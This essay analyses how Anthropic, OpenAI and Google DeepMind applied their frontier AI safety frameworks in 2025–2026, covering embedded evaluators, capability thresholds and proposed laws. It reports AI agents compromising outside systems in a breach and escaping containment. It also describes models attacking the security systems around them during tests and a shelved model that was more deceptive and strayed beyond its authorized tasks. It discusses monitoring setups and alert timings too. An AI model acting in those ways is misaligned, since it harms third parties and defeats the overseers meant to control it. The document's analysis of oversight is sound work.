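OpenAI doesn't appear to set dated goals in this account. It wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero but gives no deadline, and all the dates in 日本時事新聞's summary are for past events. Its other recent publications are also vague about dates. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and promises a framework without saying when. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says proposals on slowing AI development will come "soon", while Anthropic's are due on January 15.

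A safeguard that already works is still better than a dated promise to build one. OpenAI monitors every use of its frontier models inside the company, whereas Anthropic's broader monitoring goal is not due until January. But OpenAI's readers can't tell what it will do next or whether it is late.

OpenAI has some recurring deadlines, mostly because the law requires them. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under European rules the company must consider, at least every six months, whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI also formally assesses its Frontier Governance Framework once a year and names the subsidiaries responsible for complying with European and Californian law. These measures assign owners and dates to paperwork, but not to new safeguards.

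Google DeepMind's current rules cover how it assesses models and approves releases, and they include nothing like the projects on Anthropic's Roadmap. The company may have such projects internally, but an outsider can't use the framework to follow their progress.

### Who checks the companies

Anthropic decided for itself whether it had met each goal, and it also writes its own Risk Reports. Its policy requires an external review only in limited cases, though METR has reviewed several of the reports over the past year.

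Such reviews can reveal what a public report plays down. Because METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August report, it could see that the public version understated the acceleration of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that the speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of 2.

Embedded evaluators go further by working inside a company, where they can talk to staff and watch a model being developed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six-person team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

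A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. METR will look for misbehavior that the company's own tests may have missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for the other two.

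| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's risk team | Its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto a report but can require some redactions, and METR can say whether they affected its findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
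| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and some internal tests | Its own report, after any redactions, with no results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |

Apollo Research's assignment addresses the difficulty for which neither company has set a dated goal. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their overseers, whether models do this in tests or real work, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If OpenAI could not, finding no problems on the first two questions will be much less reassuring.

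OpenAI gives outside evaluators less access than it led people to expect. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can publish its requests and take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but thinks it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

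The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Under these terms, Transluce could report what it found in such a model to the board committee but not to the public. METR and Redwood Research published investigations of the breach, so OpenAI can allow more openness when it wants to.

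Anthropic's terms are better, but they didn't prevent extensive redactions in the October assessment. METR could disclose that text had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Pilots of six weeks and four months fall short of that, although Transluce and OpenAI plan to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027.

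Funding this work is another problem. METR and Transluce take no fees from the companies they assess. But Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is the largest resource committed to any of the actions discussed here. It also means that Anthropic will pay its own evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company concedes pooled or government funding would be better.

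None of these evaluators can stop a company from training or releasing a model. Amodei compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, notes Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管* (2026). She thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the AI company chooses them, limits what they see and can ignore their findings. Her objection is fair, but these evaluators can tell the public that a company withheld evidence, which a compliance department normally can't do.

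Evaluators could also help with competition if they could compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored them. Regular comparisons of this kind could give Anthropic some of the evidence about rivals that its promises depend on. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that negotiators were discussing a rule to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also make the companies' safeguards harder to compare.

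## What companies did when a threshold was reached

A company finds out how much its framework constrains it when a model gets close to a threshold, because following the framework may then mean delaying a nearly finished product. The framework guided the decision if the company does what the text requires and would probably have done something else without it. A decision made for a reason that isn't in the text may still be good, but the framework isn't why the company made it.

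### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for the biology graduate with a known disease agent, but it could not rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model. Under Anthropic's policy, that was enough to require the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic clearly based its decision in this case on the framework. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its ordinary protections because it could still show that the model was far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic had only wanted to look careful, it would have had little reason to treat the two models differently. The rule also let the company act without a long wait for proof, which its later trial didn't provide.

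On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by removing sophisticated insiders from the attackers the security had to stop. Anthropic had a sensible argument for the change, but it was about to need the standard, and outsiders can't tell whether the company could have met the old version in time.

The other complication emerged in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The 133 million conversations average about 400,000 a day over those eleven months.

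This may not have breached Anthropic's policy, which since October 2024 had allowed access controls and monitoring in place of the full safeguards for internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users". It is unclear whether all those contractors were trusted enough, and 133 million conversations is a lot to leave unfiltered. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's own Risk Report. The first framework rule had led Anthropic to put the filters in place for the public, and the current policy's requirement that these reports cover noteworthy lapses in safeguards probably helped to reveal the gap.

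### OpenAI and Astra

Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's rule about halting development at the Critical level.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Summer, after a security incident | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls |
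| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that it needed a broader approach than its current framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| By September 28 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October |
| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

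OpenAI published its first warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after reaching its conclusion. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, it acted because it could not rule out the danger. It cited a precedent from June 2025, when it began strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. That is a fair description of the new security controls, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of them.

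OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the security incident, in which its agents compromised another company's systems. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time, so its rule about halting development didn't apply.

The incident exposed a weakness in the approach, because if safeguards become stronger only as a model's measured ability rises, a measurement that is too low leaves the model underprotected. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that got out, and that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do. In this case, the measurement problem had consequences outside the company.

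OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. On August 18 it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, not Critical. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.

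OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. So a model could continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the rules. Stopping the agent that escaped on September 20 took longer than that.

Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, which is a lot for a company that is short of it. This is a good example of what Rumelt means by committing resources. The framework didn't specify it, and OpenAI worked it out after something had gone wrong.

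The evidence for the Critical designation was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web programs. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

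OpenAI published the designation and its finding that the safeguards were good enough in the same announcement. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also ran tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

It is hard to say whether 8.5 percent is low enough. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would work is

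1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses other filters and monitors for suspicious accounts, so an attacker's actual chance of success should be lower. But the framework sets no minimum figure by which 91.5 percent could have been judged too low.

The halt applies to a model at the Critical level, so if OpenAI had made that designation on August 7, it would have had to stop all work on Astra until it had specified the safeguards. Instead, it set new requirements, restarted the large run on August 28 and made the designation four days later. OpenAI followed the letter of its rule if the new requirements count as the missing standard. But a company could always follow the rule this way, by continuing to gather evidence until its safeguards were ready.

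OpenAI still gave something up by delaying Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI did not use the clause that lets it relax safeguards because a rival has weaker ones in any of its three announcements.

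OpenAI then held back a model for a reason its framework barely covers. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

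OpenAI's 2025 framework has no threshold for misalignment, and the company could have argued that a release met the framework's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk. OpenAI seems to have based its decision on an internal standard that it had raised over the summer. The delay is good evidence that the company will hold back a product for safety reasons, but weak evidence that the published framework made it do so. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before publishing the new edition of its framework, so outsiders still can't look up the standard that the earlier model failed and Astra passed.

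### Anthropic's automated research threshold

Anthropic's policy lets the company count a doubling of AI progress that it expects but has not yet observed. This provision became important in November 2026.

METR (2026) published its first review of Anthropic's argument about automated research on May 8. The review covered the February Risk Report, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. On November 5, METR published its review of the August report, along with a broader assessment. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

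METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

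Even a true doubling wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which also compares the current rate with what the company would have expected without much help from AI. Suppose the old rate was 1 and the new one is 2. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, and

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67,

which is less than double. This is only a rough calculation from uncertain figures, but it shows how people could agree about the speed-up and disagree about the threshold.

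Anthropic and METR disagreed slightly. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the August report was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR considered it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

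More worryingly, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors) less than a year away.

#### A determination in a prospectus

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it changed its account of the threshold in successive versions of its prospectus, which tells investors about the company and its risks. On October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it occurred. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

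On November 10 the company made the determination, based on expected progress. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had found that the model fell short of the threshold and did not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers.

The two findings are compatible, because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Counting expected progress is also sensible, because Anthropic had admitted to missing one acceleration and could miss the next if it waited for observed results.

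But outsiders can't check a forecast that Anthropic hasn't published. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR had seen some of this information but couldn't pass on the forecasts because of Anthropic's redactions.

The choice of document is also odd. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed a threshold, but sets no deadline for announcing that it has. Securities law probably influenced the timing more than the policy did, because a company selling shares can be liable for misleading investors.

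#### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's policy attaches several duties to the threshold, but some of them depend on a model having crossed it.

| Duty in version 3.4 | What triggers it | Position after November 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious security research, recording of AI development, alignment audits and strong internal red-teaming | Meeting the threshold | Under way, with the recording due by January 1, 2027 |
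| Risk Reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer | Meeting the threshold | The next regular report is due by mid-February |
| A full external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report | A report that covers a model past the threshold | Not triggered by expected progress alone |
| An analysis published within 30 days | Finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analyzed | Depends on such a finding |
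| Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Having such a model, or being about to, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals |

Williams and Freund count the plans in the first row among the measures Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do. These plans are useful, but most were already on the Roadmap, so reaching the threshold gave Anthropic little new to do.

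The third row contains a gap. Anthropic's November conclusion was about the company's progress, not about any existing model, so Anthropic could have met the threshold without having a model that must undergo full external review. Anthropic has been inviting reviewers in anyway, so this may not matter in practice, but a company should settle this sort of ambiguity before it needs the rule.

None of these duties amounts to a general pause. Anthropic wrote in November that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. A threshold is supposed to determine what a company does next, but this one mostly required Anthropic to continue work it had already planned.

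#### Criticism and delay

The Future of Life Institute criticized Anthropic on November 18, the day before the company began selling shares, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that the same technology was a competitive advantage. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wanted the company to stop pursuing such AI immediately and to push for laws that would bind its competitors too.

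Both had signed a statement against the company. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, had organized the statement, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. The share sale raised more than $81 billion.

The institute's complaint that Anthropic removed important tripwires is largely correct as a description of the policy. Anthropic answers that it faces a collective action problem, but this is less convincing from a leading developer, because Anthropic is partly setting the pace that it says it must keep up with.

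The criticism also showed how little notice the determination had attracted. Eight days after Anthropic reported meeting the threshold, the institute, which was campaigning on this subject, was still quoting the earlier line that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

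The policy required none of this. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations its specific promises don't cover, so the delay is consistent with the text. But Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes, so the main reason for them lies outside the policy.

A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators. He also took self-improving AI to be its core business plan. The company has now done somewhat more on its own than he expected, but the delay will probably have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by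 a median of two to three days.

That estimate shouldn't be the only measure of the delay. Six weeks of security work could matter a lot if the next model is the one that crosses the threshold. Still, the delay is far short of the halt to Anthropic's research that some people may have expected meeting the automated research threshold to cause.

### Gemini's early warnings

Two Gemini models set off Google DeepMind's early warning alerts in 2025.

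In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported that the model had not reached the critical level for help with cyberattacks but had passed the early warning mark. Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months. It sped up its work on safeguards and prepared a response plan, as its framework called for, and kept the model available.

The other was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning about each question. It reached the early warning mark for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google released it that August to subscribers on its most expensive plan.

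Google followed its framework in the cyber case, but the framework's wording at the time was so loose that nearly any extra effort would have satisfied it. An alert that leads to early preparation is still a good design. If OpenAI had had one, it might have specified its Critical safeguards before August 2026.

Google was also slow to tell the public. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card weeks later. The delay probably did little harm, because the warning was about a level the model hadn't reached. If the model had reached that level, people outside the company would have learned of the danger only after they could use the model.

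### How far the texts guided the decisions

| Case | What the framework required | What the company did | Where the deciding reason came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections, unless Anthropic could show the model was far enough below the threshold | Released it with those protections | The framework |
| Astra | At the Critical level, a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards, which then had to be in place during development | Paused some work, set new requirements, then designated the model | The framework for the security controls, and the incident for the two-week pause |
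| GPT-6.1 Astra | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Shelved it | Internal alignment standards |
| Anthropic's faster research | Mostly monitoring, audits, security research and reports | Disclosed it to investors, then delayed a training run | Probably securities law for the disclosure, and Amodei's proposals for the delay |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A response plan after the early warning | Sped up work on safeguards and kept the model available | The framework |

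The framework's text had the most influence in the case of Opus 4. Anthropic had decided in advance what would trigger the safeguards and what they would be, and it had given itself the burden of proof, so there was little left to argue about when the evidence turned out to be unclear. At the higher thresholds, OpenAI and Anthropic had written down the trigger but not a full response, so both had to improvise.

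Companies improvised cautious responses, which should count against the most cynical view of the frameworks, that they are only public relations. If that were true, OpenAI would hardly have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a failing that its framework left the company to define.

Companies announce their delays but rarely announce that someone proposed a delay and was overruled, so the known cases could make the companies look more careful than they are. The delays were also short. OpenAI delayed some training by two weeks and its largest run by somewhat longer, and about six weeks passed between the planned month for GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. No company has yet had to choose between following its framework and keeping its place among the leaders.

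Companies gave up the most when they doubted whether they could contain or trust their own models, which is the difficulty their frameworks explain least well. OpenAI paused for two weeks after a containment failure and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment tests. Anthropic put off its next training run to work on security and alignment. Competition, the difficulty that Anthropic's policy puts first, didn't prevent any of these delays, although it may have kept them short.

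The companies could write much of this new practice into their frameworks. OpenAI could publish the alignment results that a Critical model must achieve before release. Anthropic could add its 14-day wait to its policy. Any change to the wait would then need board approval and be recorded in the changelog, whereas Anthropic could now end the wait after one model without amending the policy.

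## Whether the strategy is written somewhere else

Anthropic's 14-day wait comes from an essay by its chief executive, and its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention it. This suggests an objection to looking for a strategy in a safety framework. A framework may just be a risk-management procedure, like a fire code that specifies how many exits a theater needs. The code doesn't need a diagnosis of why theaters burn, because an inspector only has to count the exits. An AI company could likewise do its strategic thinking elsewhere and use the framework for the rules its staff must follow when a model crosses a threshold.

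The companies partly agree with this objection. Anthropic describes its policy as "only one part of our overall approach to safety", and when it rewrote the policy in February, it explained its reasons for the changes in a separate post. Some good evidence also supports the objection. The rule that worked best in practice was the burden of proof that led Anthropic to give Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards, and staff could apply it without agreeing on why AI safety is hard.

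To be fair to the companies, we should apply the same test to their other documents. If one contains a diagnosis, it also matters whether the framework's rules follow from it.

### Anthropic's essays

Anthropic wrote *Core views on AI safety* (2023) partly to explain its strategy, and published it six months before its first policy. It says that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It explains why by comparing people overseeing a system more capable than themselves to a chess novice, who can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It adds that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy systems they can't trust.

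The policy that follows is to study safety on the most capable models. Anthropic considers using smaller models instead but argues that researchers couldn't learn enough from them, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Anyone who rejects that argument has to reject the policy too, so the essay passes the second question of the reading test.

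The diagnosis is also convenient for people who want to build frontier models. The researcher Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic hardly discussed incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

The essay is weaker at ruling things out. Anthropic describes an optimistic scenario, in which existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and an intermediate one, in which catastrophe is plausible but focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic spreads its research across all three, calls this a portfolio, and endorses the saying that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". This is honest about the uncertainty, but spreading effort can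 also be a way to avoid choosing. The essay's firmest rule is that Anthropic should assume it may be in the pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't.

That rule would be useful in the Responsible Scaling Policy, where Anthropic could specify what evidence would convince it that safety was unsolvable and what it would then stop doing. The essay did lead to the policy in one respect, because in it Anthropic announced plans to commit publicly to developing models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. But version 3.4 of the policy doesn't refer to the essay or use its three scenarios.

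#### The race to the top

In November 2026, Amodei gave a fuller answer to Matuschak's question about other laboratories. He calls his theory the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. When a candidate joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

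This could form the basis of a strategy. Competition normally rewards haste, so Anthropic tries to make caution attract recruits and customers. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it will advance its recommendations partly through "example-setting", without explaining why anybody would follow the example. The evidence for the mechanism is Amodei's own experience, and he admits that although a company in the lead has more power to raise the others' standards, its lead also speeds up the whole field.

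Amodei adds in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic can raise standards from second place, it has less reason to be first. He also thinks the standards Anthropic wants others to match are still badly inadequate, in which case getting everybody to match them wouldn't be worth a faster race.

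#### Slow laws and fast models

Amodei has named two further difficulties in 2026. One, described in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is that government is slow. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

By September, Amodei was more worried about the speed of AI itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet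 with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's diagnosis is that safety work takes time and that AI-driven research is leaving less time for it. He would have opposed the same policy three years earlier because the models of 2023 were, in his view, too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei passes the second question more clearly than most of the companies' documents do, because he states the rival diagnosis himself and shows that it led him to the opposite policy.

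The policy excludes options that sensible people want. Amodei rejects both a halt to training, which many of Anthropic's critics demand, and continuing at full speed. Anthropic then began letting evaluators work inside the company and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, as Anthropic describes it, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

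1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or further training.
3. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
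5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The fifth principle would resemble the if-then commitments in the early frameworks. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes it as capability thresholds that would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic withdrew a similar promise in February. The proposal is still consistent with the company's account of competition, because a law would bind its rivals too.

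Anthropic has also assigned staff to act on the diagnosis. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from teams that improve models' capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including some of the most senior. The public Roadmap contains no such commitment of staff. But Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, and Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while the shortest he proposes requiring by law is 60.

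#### A diagnosis in four places

Taken together, Anthropic's documents contain a good diagnosis. Nobody knows how to make very powerful models reliably safe, and finding out takes time. Competition and AI-driven research both shorten the time available. Laws could restore that time, but legislators are slow to pass them.

A reader has to assemble the strategy from documents written over more than three years. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains the part about competition, and its threshold for automated research reflects the worry about speed. But that version took effect two months before the first pacing essay, and Anthropic hasn't revised the policy since.

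The largest gap concerns how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had already argued that the company's approach is great if its methods can solve the problems, but that things look grim otherwise. In 2023, Anthropic treated the problem's difficulty as an open question and made it a priority to find out which scenario it was in. Amodei now believes that it is possible to build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but the policy includes no test for when to change that belief.

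### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's best candidate for a strategy written elsewhere is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues from April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and explains what causes misalignment. Developers may accidentally reward the wrong behavior. A model may also learn a goal that fits its training but makes it misbehave in new situations. As models become more capable than people, people find it harder to judge whether the models' work is good.

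The researchers therefore propose two lines of defense. The first is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people to judge its output. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, so that it can do little harm if the training fails. They also state their assumptions, one of which is that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research. Smooth growth would give people a chance to test their methods and correct mistakes. If capabilities arrived in large jumps, the researchers would need to rethink the plan.

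Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* applies some of this through its threshold for stealth and its safety cases for models that can automate research. But Google can still accept a stealthy model without further safeguards if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. The paper proposes a second line of defense because that judgment could be wrong. The framework doesn't include the strong argument that Google's own researchers made for restricting such a model anyway.

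*How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's general approach. OpenAI used to imagine AGI arriving in a single leap, and treated early systems such as GPT-2 with more caution than their abilities warranted. It now expects a continuous series of more capable systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore releases models in stages and studies how people use and misuse them.

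This also passes the second test, because OpenAI changed its policy when it changed its diagnosis. It also helps explain the Preparedness Framework's "instantaneous or irremediable" condition, since the framework covers the exceptions to the company's usual method. The Hugging Face breach exposed a different weakness in that method, because studying how the public used earlier models gave little warning about an internal research model.

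The two companies' proposals for legislation fit their different outlooks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework could not block a deployment. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety that would let the government block or reverse deployments. A company that expects to learn mainly from releases has more to lose from a veto over them, although it may also have commercial reasons to oppose one.

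### What the law requires

The frameworks include some of their content because legislators require it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must describe how they set and assess thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased weights, respond to incidents and manage the risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

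In Europe, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to identify and analyze severe risks, define levels of risk, decide which risks are acceptable and assign responsibility for managing them.

All three are about thresholds, procedures and disclosure. None requires a company to explain what makes safety hard to achieve, or to rank the difficulties. The European code comes closest, because it requires a company to justify its conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. Rumelt would recognize this as treating a judgment like a hypothesis. But the requirement applies to individual models, not to the reasoning behind the framework.

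Legislators had sensible reasons to stop there. A regulator can check whether a company has published a threshold but can't easily tell whether its diagnosis is sincere, and a compulsory diagnosis could quickly become fluff.

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law follows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, under a system of ratings and assignments meant to stop them from choosing the most lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the plan, calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient", and the company wants governments to play a larger role.

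### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has responded to these laws by splitting its rules between two documents. It announced the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and kept the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law | To meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe |
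| Scale of severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Included, but exploratory and without defined tiers |
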